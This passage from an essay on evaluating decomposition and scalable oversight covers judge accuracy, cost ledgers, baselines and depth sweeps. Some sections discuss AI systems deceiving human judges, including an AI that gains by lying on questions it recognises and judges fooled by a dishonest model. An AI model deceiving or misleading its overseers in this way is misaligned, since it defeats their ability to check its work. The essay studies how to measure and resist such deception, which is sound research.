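The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study. The same person wrote each claim and its tree, with instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. This could have favoured depth 2 before any judge saw the evidence, and it limits the results to claims that need only a small step beyond the text. One group should write the claims without knowing which depths the experiment will test, and another group should build the trees.

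The limit on how much text judges could read differed by depth. Depth-1 judges saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations, while depth-2 judges evaluating a root claim saw up to 400 characters of subclaims. Both could also see 200 characters of rebuttals. Any gain at depth 2 might therefore have come from reading more text, although some of the extra characters were standard wording. Judges should have the same character limit at every depth.

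Many participants judged several steps of the same tree. Ought avoided this where it could, excluded people who said they knew too much, and never showed anyone both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of a tree. Giving each person only one step per tree would be more reliable.

The instructions to judges changed slightly during the study. Ought did not think this mattered, but if one depth had received more of its judgments after a change, better instructions could have looked like an effect of depth. Experimenters should finish revising the instructions in the pilot. If they have to revise them later, they should do so at all depths on the same day and report the results before and after the change separately.

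Ought also kept collecting judgments for some steps after reaching four, partly to keep its participants supplied with work. Collecting a fixed number per step would avoid this, and participants could work on spare trees that the experimenters don't plan to analyse.

### Accepting false claims

Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but in oversight, accepting a bad answer is often worse than rejecting a good one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that when verdicts serve as rewards in training, a false positive teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds a reward the model deserved.

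Two rules with similar accuracy can accept very different numbers of false claims. At the 25th percentile, Ought found a step below 25% in nine of the trees with false claims and in one of those with true claims. A threshold of 25% would have accepted 23 true claims and 16 false ones, for an accuracy of 0.65 and a precision of 0.59. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, the rule had an accuracy of 0.67 but accepted only one false claim.

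Accuracy can also be misleadingly high for a rule that nearly always gives the same verdict. The depth-0 rule rejected 49 of 51 claims and scored 0.55. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for accepting and for rejecting. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Ought's macro-F1 scores would be 0.42, 0.61 and 0.67 for the three depths, so depth 0 looks much worse than its accuracy suggests. But macro-F1 still does not count false positives as worse than false negatives.

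Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of claims that are true, which was about half in Ought's study. The depth-2 rule accepted 42% of true claims and 4% of false ones. If only a tenth of the claims had been true, the same rates would have given a precision of 54% instead of 91%. Experimenters should therefore report what share of true claims and what share of false claims a rule accepts, so that readers can work out the precision for other mixes of true and false claims.

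Precision is also often calculated from very few cases. At depth 2, it was 10 out of 11. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from 74% to 108%, but precision can't exceed 100%. For the 2 out of 2 at depth 0, the formula gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are unreliable for small samples and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate. The Wilson interval is 62% to 98% for the depth-2 result and 34% to 100% for the depth-0 result.

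### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which an AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In a small trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would therefore be more than 90% accurate, and could score higher than a weak judge using a careful method. But OpenTrust involves no oversight, so a dishonest system would deceive the judge every time.

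They also object to the usual comparisons. A judge who gets no help often has less information than one who watches a debate, so debate should easily do better. In consultancy, the judge hears only one side, which is wrong half the time, so consultancy is also easy to beat.

Their alternative is the *agent score difference*, which measures how much better a system does by arguing for the truth. The researchers run the method twice for each question, once with the system arguing for the correct answer and once with it arguing for a wrong one. If the judge gives the system's answer a probability of p_T in the first run and p_F in the second, the score is

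log p_T − log p_F.

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, since they come from separate runs. OpenTrust scores 0 because the judge believes both systems completely.

Sudhir and colleagues tried this with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their variant of the score, as they write it, equals 2(p_T − p_F), so it ranges from −2 to 2. Four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, a judge without help scored 1.24, and four versions of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate did far better than consultancy but only slightly better than no help. A study that compares debate only with consultancy, as Michael and colleagues did with their hidden stories, may therefore mostly measure how bad consultancy is.

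Elasky and colleagues deal with the weak comparison differently. Their consultant argues for the answer it produced itself, so it never has to defend a claim it would reject. Sudhir and colleagues object that the results then depend on how honest current models are. The design suits a developer who wants to know whether a judge can correctly label the answers of today's models. It is less informative about a system that has a reason to lie, which is the case the agent score difference is meant for.

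Experimenters could use the same idea for decomposition by having experts build one tree for each of two rival answers to the same question. Ought's study allows only a rough version, because its true and false claims were about different reviews. The rule's acceptance rate was higher for true claims than for false ones by 8 percentage points at depth 0, 28 at depth 1 and 38 at depth 2. So an expert who wanted a claim accepted would usually have done better to make a true one, although these figures also depend on settings Ought chose after seeing the data.

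The measure has limits, most of which Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers must know the correct answer and instruct a model to argue for the wrong one. A model that lies on request may be less persuasive than one with its own reasons to deceive. The score does not measure how often the judge ends up with the right answer, so researchers still need an accuracy figure for a tree meant to answer questions.

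An average can also hide dangerous cases. If telling the truth scores 1 point better than lying on 90 questions and 1 point worse on the other 10, its average advantage is 0.8 points, but a system that recognises those 10 questions would score higher by lying on them. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well. In a decomposition experiment, the experimenters could give an expert several attempts to get each false claim accepted and count how many claims are accepted at least once.

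## Counting cost and choosing a fair baseline

Ought's depth-2 trees took about 32 judgments each, and its depth-1 trees about seven. Depth 2 therefore used more than four times as many judgments to get between one and three more trees right. The depth-1 trees might have done just as well if Ought had put the same effort into them, for instance by letting each judge read more of the review. To find out whether decomposition is worth the effort, experimenters have to record how much effort each method takes and compare the tree with another method that takes as much.

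### What to count

*Human time* is the total number of minutes that people work. Experimenters should list the time of the trusted person who makes the final decision separately from contractors' time, because that person's time may be much harder to get. *Elapsed time* is how long the answer takes to arrive. Ought's groups needed roughly twelve times as much working time as one person to answer SAT questions, but people on different branches can work at once, so a large group could in principle finish sooner.

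For models, experimenters can count calls, tokens and money. Input tokens are the text a model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes, usually including its reasoning. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared methods by number of calls, total tokens and price. The price is

α_I n_I + α_O n_O,

where n_I and n_O are the numbers of input and output tokens and the two α's are the prices per token. Software can log most of this automatically. In an industrial-agents competition that Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, the organisers recorded tokens sent, calls and clock time for every run.

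There are also fixed costs, such as training workers and writing their strategies. These are easy to forget because they come before the first question.

The following invented ledger compares two methods that are right equally often. In the first, a model reads a whole document and a person checks its answer. In the second, a tree of 20 model calls divides the document and the person checks the top of the tree. Input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10 per million.

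| For one question | One model | Tree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model calls | 1 | 20 |
| Input tokens | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Output tokens, with reasoning | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Total tokens | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Model cost | $0.42 | $0.36 |
| Elapsed time | 15 min | 5 min |
| Checker's time | 10 min | 4 min |
| Preparation, once only | none | 40 hours |

The single model uses fewer calls and fewer total tokens. The tree costs less because it produces less output, but if output tokens were priced the same as input tokens, the single model would be cheaper, at 18 cents against 20. The tree also saves the checker six minutes per question, so it takes 400 questions to save as much time as its 40 hours of preparation took. At $30 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs $5, about twelve times as much as the model, so comparing only model costs leaves out most of the total cost.

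The choice of unit matters in real experiments too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of programming agents used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising as the team grew. A team of about eight is therefore the most efficient per agent, even though smaller teams use fewer tokens in total.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared one customer-service agent with a team of three. In their pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. An equal limit on total tokens would therefore have mostly counted the team's rereading of the same instructions, so Yang and Shi limited output tokens instead. That choice isn't neutral either, because it leaves rereading uncounted. Comparisons of price also need to account for the lower rate providers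 charge for input they have stored from an earlier call. Pricing all input at the full rate would have overstated one agent's cost by 42%.

Experimenters can also limit several units at once. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent separate limits on steps, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. For each of the six, the limits an agent passes to other agents can't add up to more than its own. Seconds are added together even when agents run at the same time, so the limit on seconds caps total working time rather than elapsed time.

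### What to compare the tree with

Four baselines answer different questions.

| Baseline | What it gets | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One bounded worker | The limits of a single node | Does the tree add anything? |
| One worker with the whole budget | Everything the tree may use | Is it better not to divide the work? |
| Independent attempts and a vote | The tree's budget, shared among workers who each try the whole question | Does the gain come only from having more tries? |
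| An unbounded expert | The full context and as long as necessary | How much room is there to improve? |

The expert baseline is a ceiling on performance, which is why Bowman and colleagues chose tasks on which specialists succeed. The expert doesn't need to fit the budget. The second and third baselines are equal-cost, and an experiment should include both if possible, because a single worker may stop long before the budget runs out, while a vote can always use up the rest.

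Wang and colleagues explain when voting helps. Suppose attempts are independent and all the wrong ones give the same answer. A majority of five is then right 68% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance. More votes therefore improve answers to easier questions and worsen answers to harder ones. Voting is also hard to use with long written answers.

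A further baseline separates the effect of dividing the work from the effect of the strategy. Yang and Shi designed a single agent that plans and reviews its work as the team does, but in one context and under the same limit. EleutherAI used a simpler control of this kind, adding blank tokens to its direct condition to give it as much processing as the stepwise one.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues gave each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, mostly with GPT-3.5. Voting among independent answers usually beat more elaborate methods, including Least-to-Most Prompting, which breaks a question into simpler ones. It also beat debate among six agents. The first six calls of such a debate produce six independent answers, just as voting does. After that, more independent answers helped more than further rounds of debate, in which the agents' answers became more alike.

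Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several partial solutions and drops the weak ones, was an exception. It clearly beat voting on a number puzzle with GPT-4, even at equal budgets, but lost with GPT-3.5.

### Five designs against one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of reasoning tokens. Prompts and final answers didn't count. The single agent made one call with the whole budget, and the other designs divided it among their workers:

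- Sequential: a planner splits the question into steps, workers do them in order, and another call writes the answer.
- Parallel subtasks: a planner splits the question into independent parts, which workers answer separately.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
- Debate: two agents answer the question and criticise each other.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

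The questions came from FRAMES, a set of multi-step factual questions, and from the four-step questions in MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The accuracies are averages over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
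| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored three points higher than the best alternative. With 10,000, it was practically level with three of the five alternatives. The other two, sequential and parallel subtasks, were still about three to four points behind. Those are the two designs that split up the question, so this is evidence against decomposition for these questions, and weaker evidence against using several agents.

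Some results favour multiple agents. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate got 47.0% and the single agent got 41.9%. A second version of the single agent, which had to consider several interpretations of the question first, got 45.5%. Counting this version is therefore part of why Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent is the best or statistically tied above the smallest budget. An experimenter who tunes the prompts for a tree should put as much effort into the baseline's prompt.

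The published error margins also look too small. The 95% interval for Qwen's 26.0% on MuSiQue is 26.0% to 27.1%, but 1,175 questions should give a margin of about 2.5 points either way. The question-by-question results are more convincing. With Gemini Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential design was right on 72. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. In 23 of those 124 cases, the sequential design reached the correct answer in its reasoning but did not give it as its final answer, which is a failure of recombination.

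The token budgets were only upper limits. With Qwen on MuSiQue and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single agent used 1,462 and scored 27.1%, while the ensemble used 6,230 and scored 24.5%. This strengthens the case that the single agent is more efficient, but it doesn't show how the single agent would score if it used four times as many tokens.

Two features limit what the study can show about factored cognition. The prompts contained no source documents, so the single agent never had too much to read, and a tree might do better with a very long text. The workers also saw the original question, and those in the sequential design saw the whole plan, so a tree with isolated workers might do worse.

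### Why messages cannot add information

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that workers pass on in a multi-agent system. The *mutual information* I(Y;C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. If the workers produce M from C alone, then

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

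Anyone who has C can write the same messages as the multi-agent system and then give the same answer. The best possible use of C therefore can't have a higher error rate than the best possible use of M. In the Habakkuk example, someone who has the whole article can write the note about the small boat, but someone who has only the note can't recover the doubts it leaves out.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly. People use decomposition because workers can't do that. The inequality also doesn't account for the effort of working out Y from C. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so a message saying they are 83 and 97 adds no information in this sense, though it saves the reader a calculation. And if a worker looks up something outside C, M can contain information that the single agent never had.

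Tran and Kiela tested the assumption about context by damaging Qwen's reasoning before it answered. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential design 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the single agent fell to 20.0%, while the sequential design scored 22.5%. But when they instead added up to 30 irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead, and irrelevant sentences resemble what a reader meets in a long document more than random tokens do. Xu and colleagues' experiment with 128,000-token texts is still the better evidence that splitting can help with long texts.

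### Budgets that are not really equal

Researchers who run an open model themselves can cut off its reasoning at an exact limit. With Gemini, Tran and Kiela could only request a budget, which Google describes as a guide. When they requested 10,000 tokens from Gemini Flash on MuSiQue, the single agent's reported reasoning averaged 1,687 tokens. Its visible reasoning came to only about 359 tokens, compared with 354 when they requested 1,000.

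Tran and Kiela say the reported count is inflated. They also suggest it may include reasoning that the provider doesn't show, in which case the count is accurate. Outside researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

Small budgets caused a different problem. With a request of 100 tokens, Gemini Pro's sequential design scored 65.4% on FRAMES and the single agent 36.8%, but the reported counts were 281 and 84 tokens, respectively. Much of the sequential design's apparent advantage may come from having more than three times as much reasoning. For this reason, the results from Qwen and DeepSeek are easier to trust. With DeepSeek on MuSiQue and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 40.7% and the sequential design 32.0%.

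The wording of the questions also affected the scores. Swapping a few stock phrases, such as "When was" for "At what time was", lowered the Gemini Flash single agent's score from 33.1% to 32.6%. When a model rewrote the questions completely, the score rose to 35.8%. The sequential design scored lower than the single agent each time, with 28.7% on the original questions, 27.8% after the phrase swaps and 30.8% after the full rewrite. Tran and Kiela suspect that the models had memorised the original questions, but memorisation should have made the originals easier. Perhaps the rewritten questions were clearer.

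An exact limit can distort a comparison too. Yang and Shi gave their team up to four times what the single agent typically spent, and let the single agent run without a limit. In the 13 main comparisons, the team did worse in 12 and tied in one. It ran out of tokens in 666 of 1,950 conversations, and these accounted for 74% of its average loss. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in three comparisons, the team caught up in one, but used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. The team also had a design fault, because its planner couldn't see the definitions of the tools it was giving instructions about. Running a method both with and without a limit helps to distinguish a bad method from one whose budget was too small.

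### Votes against frameworks, and an expert's plan

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that automatically design a team of model calls or choose one for each question. The baseline was a majority vote among five attempts. With GPT-5, the vote beat all six frameworks on graduate-level science questions, software repairs and web research. Some frameworks cost more than ten times as much as the vote.

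The paper's summary is stronger than its results, so the exceptions matter. On very hard mathematics problems, five of the six frameworks beat GPT-5's vote. The best scored 38.2% against the vote's 33.9%, but it cost eleven times as much, so its gain may only reflect the extra spending. Another scored 37.6% and cost only 27% more than the vote, which is a reasonable case for that framework.

Many of the automatically designed workflows were just voting schemes. Half of the 14 that one framework produced only ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers.

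The researchers then built a task that suits decomposition. Each problem lists share prices and several investors' trades, and asks which investor could have reached a profit target first, or last. An expert designed a team of agents for the task. One agent identifies the investors and targets, others find the relevant trades and prices, and others do the calculations. An ordinary program runs the investors' branches in parallel and compares the results. GPT-5's results were as follows.

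| Method | Correct | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| One attempt | 48.5% | $147 |
| Vote among five attempts | 57.0% | $478 |
| Best automated framework | 63.0% | $910 |
| Expert's decomposition | 96.5% | $555 |

The expert's design scored almost 40 points higher than the vote and cost 16% more. The design also needed a capable model, since GPT-4o's score rose only from 22.1% to 22.6%.

This is the best evidence here that decomposition can win at similar cost, but the comparison favours the expert. The frameworks' costs include their automatic search for a design, while the $555 doesn't include the expert's working time. The single agent also got neither the expert's procedure nor the program that made the final comparison. A fairer baseline would give one GPT-5 agent both. As with arithmetic, the task came with a natural split, so it doesn't test whether workers can find one.

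Task structure probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs with matched computation. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. These are relative changes, so a rise from 20% to 36% would count as 80%. Task length also matters, since decomposition may do better only once a task reaches a certain depth.

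### Equal computation or equal human time

Most of these studies try to give the decomposed system and the baseline equal computation. Almost any method improves with more attempts, so an unequal comparison can't show that decomposition caused the gain. Developers can also spend the same money on a larger model or longer reasoning, and if that gives them a more capable system, they will be tempted to choose it even if the decomposed system is safer.

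Researchers who study oversight have a good reason to hold trusted human time equal instead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term "scalable oversight" to a 2016 paper that defined the problem as using limited human oversight effectively. Suppose an expert needs five hours to check a long contract reliably, but can do it in ten minutes with a tree that uses $50 of model calls. A single model might write an equally good review for $5, but the expert would still have to decide whether to believe it. The tree is poor value for producing reviews, but it may be well worth $50 for checking them.

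Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, count both the model's work and the human judge's. In one of their theorems, the honest debater has to do work proportional to at most T log T for a task that takes T steps. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so debate might multiply the model's work by about 20. The number of questions for the human judge stays constant however large T is. The theorem assumes that the debaters can write out the reasoning in steps a person could check, which is what decomposition experiments are meant to test.

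*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gets a similar result with only one AI system, and also counts the checker's computation separately from questions to people. One version requires that the final answer stay the same if a small share of the human judgements change, so people can check a random sample of them. If more than 1% of the judgements are false, a sample of 300 will include a false one at least 95% of the time, whether there are 10,000 in total or ten million. The full method also has to verify that the AI system asked the right questions.

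Equal human time is the better test for oversight, but on its own it lets the tree use unlimited computation, so the baseline should get the same computation too. One group of people could spend ten minutes each with a tree, and another ten minutes each with a single model that can use as many tokens as the whole tree and answer their questions. If the first group judges answers more accurately, decomposition has made better use of the people's time. Both groups also need some answers from a model that is trying to mislead them. Otherwise the second group could do well just by trusting the model, as in Sudhir and colleagues' OpenTrust.

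The right way to test whether decomposition makes AI systems more capable is to compare it with a baseline that uses the same amount of computation. Iterated amplification is a partial exception, because a decomposition tree that performs worse than that baseline could still provide useful training data.

Experimenters who log every cost don't have to choose before they run the trees. *READY or Not* (2026) does this for AI agents in businesses, reporting the burden on human overseers separately from operating cost. The human total should include the hours trusted people spend training workers and writing strategies. In the invented ledger, the tree saves the checker ten hours over 100 questions, but the people running it spent 40 hours on preparation.

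## Measuring how accuracy changes with budget and depth

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it covers only one budget. Tran and Kiela's sequential design beat the single agent at a budget of 100 reasoning tokens but lost to it at 1,000, so an experimenter who tested only one of these budgets would have missed the reversal.

The case for decomposition also depends mostly on how accuracy changes as trees grow. Supervisors may one day have to check work far larger than anything in an experiment, and they would use far larger trees. A tree that scores 60% but improves every time its budget doubles may therefore be better evidence for factored cognition than a tree that scores 75% and has stopped improving.

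### Changing one setting at a time

A *sweep* runs the same root questions at several values of one setting while the others stay fixed. Four settings matter most in a decomposition tree.

| Setting | Possible values | What a rise in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Smaller questions are easier, and the answers survive the extra handoffs |
| Sub-questions per node | 2, 3, 5 | Workers had been leaving out questions that mattered |
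| Votes per node | 1, 3, 9 | Workers make random mistakes that others can outvote |
| Budget per node | 200, 400, 800 characters | The limit had been too tight |

Deeper trees also use more tokens in total. With three sub-questions per node, a tree has 13 nodes at depth 2 and 121 at depth 4. The experimenters can run a second sweep that holds the total budget fixed. With 12,100 tokens for the whole tree, each node gets about 930 at depth 2 and 100 at depth 4. The original sweep shows whether extra levels help at all, and the second shows whether they help more than giving each worker more tokens.

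If accuracy rises with budget or depth, the extra work improves the tree's answers, at least within the range tested. If accuracy falls, the extra work adds more mistakes than it removes. This can happen simply because the questions are too easy, since if one split is enough, extra levels can only do harm. Experimenters should therefore plot easy and hard questions separately.

A flat curve is the hardest to interpret. Workers may not be using the extra budget, as when Tran and Kiela's single agent stopped far below its limit. They may all be making the same mistakes, so more votes don't help. Or the benefit of smaller questions and the harm from extra handoffs may cancel out.

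Changing only one setting at a time can miss combinations that work. Suppose every node has to be right and each worker is right 95% of the time. A tree of 13 nodes then succeeds 51% of the time, and a tree of 121 nodes 0.2% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent votes at each node raises these figures to 91% and 41%. A depth sweep with one vote per node would make deep trees look hopeless when they mainly need error correction.

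### Trees of recursive models

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) ran a small depth sweep with *recursive language models*. Such a model receives a long text as a variable in a programming environment, where it can write code to examine the text and call itself on pieces of it. At depth 1, these calls go to an ordinary model. At depth 2, the called models can make further calls. One task was to find a single phrase in a long text, and the other, OOLONG, was to classify and count nearly all the entries in a list.

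| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding a phrase | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, finding a phrase | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink". Depth certainly slowed DeepSeek, which took 3.6 seconds to find a phrase at depth 0 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because each figure comes from one run on 20 questions. DeepSeek's fall from 20 correct answers to 14 is hard to attribute to chance, but none of the differences between depths 1 and 2 is large enough to rule out chance.

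DeepSeek's jump from 0% to 42.1% is also misleading. Wang inspected a run that scored 0% and saw that the model had found the answers but had written long explanations instead of using the required format. The improvement at depth 1 may therefore come more from better formatting than from better counting.

The shape of such a curve also depends on how much practice the workers have had, whether they are people or models. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes training a model to decide when to delegate, how to word sub-tasks and how to combine the results, and reports gains at depths above 1. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) cites evidence that a model trained on shallow trees can work in deeper ones. A falling curve from untrained models or from beginners like Ought's is therefore weak evidence about what trained workers could do.

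There is also a theoretical reason to test greater depths. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion with a fixed depth limit adds no more power than letting one model summarise its own work as it goes. If the depth can grow with the size of the problem, recursion can solve problems that a single model with the same amount of context cannot. The proof only shows what is possible in principle, and real models may not find those solutions. Still, a sweep that stops at depth 2 could miss the main advantage of recursion.

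### A model of long contexts and handoffs

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, by Akshit Anchan and Nayonika Sen, tries to predict when dividing a task becomes worthwhile. Their task is a chain of L steps, all of which must succeed. They call L the depth of the task, but it is the length of the chain, not the number of levels in a tree.

A single agent starts with a task description of c₀ tokens and accumulates k more at each step, so it has c₀ + kt tokens in its context at step t. The probability that a step fails, ε, rises with the amount of context. Anchan and Sen convert it into a *log-loss*,

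g = −log(1 − ε),

using the natural logarithm. The log-loss of a step that fails 5% of the time is about 0.051. Log-losses are convenient because they add up. If the steps fail independently and their log-losses add up to G, the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−G).

In the simplest divided system, a new agent does each step after reading a summary of s tokens from the agent before it. Its context is always c₀ + s + k tokens, so it doesn't get worse as the task goes on. But each handoff adds a log-loss of h, because the summary may leave out something important. Compared with a new agent, the single agent's extra log-loss at step t is

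a_t = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k).

Dividing the task works better if a₂ + a₃ + … + a_L is greater than (L − 1)h, meaning that the harm new agents avoid by having less to read exceeds the total harm from the handoffs.

To illustrate this, Anchan and Sen imagine an agent that reconciles a ledger, with one transaction per step. The description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400 and a summary takes 300. They assume that a context of c tokens gives a log-loss of 0.002 + 0.000005c and that each handoff costs 0.02. They chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them.

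A new agent has 1,700 tokens to read and fails about 1% of the time. The single agent fails about 5% of the time at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the 100th. From the 12th transaction on, its extra log-loss is greater than the cost of a handoff. Dividing the task doesn't win immediately, because all the earlier handoffs did more harm than good. For a straight-line curve with slope λ, the condition for winning becomes

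L > 2(h + λs)/(λk) = 2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5,

so a new agent for every transaction first wins at 22 transactions. The same assumptions give these chances of getting the whole ledger right:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every transaction | New agent every five |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

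Five transactions per agent works better because it needs far fewer handoffs. Under the model, the best number for long tasks is about √(2h/(λk)), or 4.5 in this case. The best number is lower when handoffs do less harm and higher when the agents handle long contexts well.

The table also shows that even the best of the three systems fails five times out of six at 100 transactions.

### Measuring the cost of a handoff

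Anchan and Sen then tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on computer-generated ledgers. The agent kept a running balance, and some transactions referred to an earlier one only by its number, so the agent had to remember the amount or read it in the handoff note. In 17,000 steps by a single agent, the failure rate rose from 2.7% when the context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was above 36,000.

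Handoff loss was measured with paired runs on another 100 ledgers. An agent did twelve transactions, and the model then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a new conversation that started from a note. Agents that continued in the same conversation failed at 5.2% of the scored steps, compared with 2.0% for those that started from a note of the standard length.

So handing over helped overall, but the raw difference combines the harm from information lost in the note with the benefit of a shorter context for the new agent. Anchan and Sen used the measured curve to estimate how much the shorter context should have helped. The real improvement was slightly smaller, and they attribute the shortfall to the note. They also added a penalty for notes that failed to pass on the balance, which happened once in 100 ledgers.

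The total came to 0.036 per handoff, equivalent to a 3.5% chance of failure. The 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, however, so the notes may have done no harm. The estimate was lower for longer notes, as one would expect, falling from 0.077 at 137 tokens to 0.015 at 255.

An experiment with people can use the same idea, but nobody can do the same five steps twice without remembering them. Experimenters could instead interrupt many workers at the same point and randomly choose who continues and who hands the work over to a newcomer.

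### Predictions for longer ledgers

Anchan and Sen used the curve and the accuracy lost in handoffs to predict that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to beat a single agent once ledgers reached 10 transactions. They compared the two systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. A ledger counted as correct if every scored step was right and every note included the balance.

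| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain won at every length, and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. This is a more demanding test than most studies of decomposition attempt, because the prediction was based only on measurements of single agents and individual handoffs.

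However, Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete. For example, they left out fees, which are a percentage of the balance and so come out wrong after any earlier mistake. The chain also did better when they scored only the final balance, but the close match with the predictions might not hold in a new test with the method fixed beforehand. A margin of 9 points is also generous when the success rate is only 11%.

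The experiment did not test the crossing directly, because the shortest ledgers had 20 transactions. Resampling the data put the predicted crossing anywhere from 6 to 27 transactions. A direct test would need many ledgers, since the two systems should be almost equally accurate near that point. If a handoff lowers accuracy by 3 points and the systems disagree on one ledger in five, Miller's formula gives a required sample of about 1,700 ledgers. The results cover only one model and one task.

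The two systems had the same limit for each step, but the chain wrote its notes in addition to that limit. It generated twice as many tokens as the single agent at 20 transactions and about the same number at 100. At 100 transactions, the single agent read ten times as much as the chain because it reread its whole history at every step.

An earlier trial by Anchan and Sen shows how much such curves depend on the definition of failure. They put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers barely changed, from 5.5% with almost no extra text to 6.0% with the most. But when they also counted answers without the required final line as failures, the failure rate rose from 5.5% to 29.5% over the same range. There may be a strong reason to divide the work, but only if answers without the final line count as failures.

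### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues' Towers of Hanoi run is the longest successful chain in this literature. It depended on voting at every step. For each move, the system kept asking the model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

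p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k).

A model that makes one mistake per 1,000 moves has practically no chance of making 1,048,575 correct moves in a row without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes on each move raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

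Small pieces make this voting practical. If an agent gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-move piece without error only 37% of the time, so two votes would seldom agree. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per piece.

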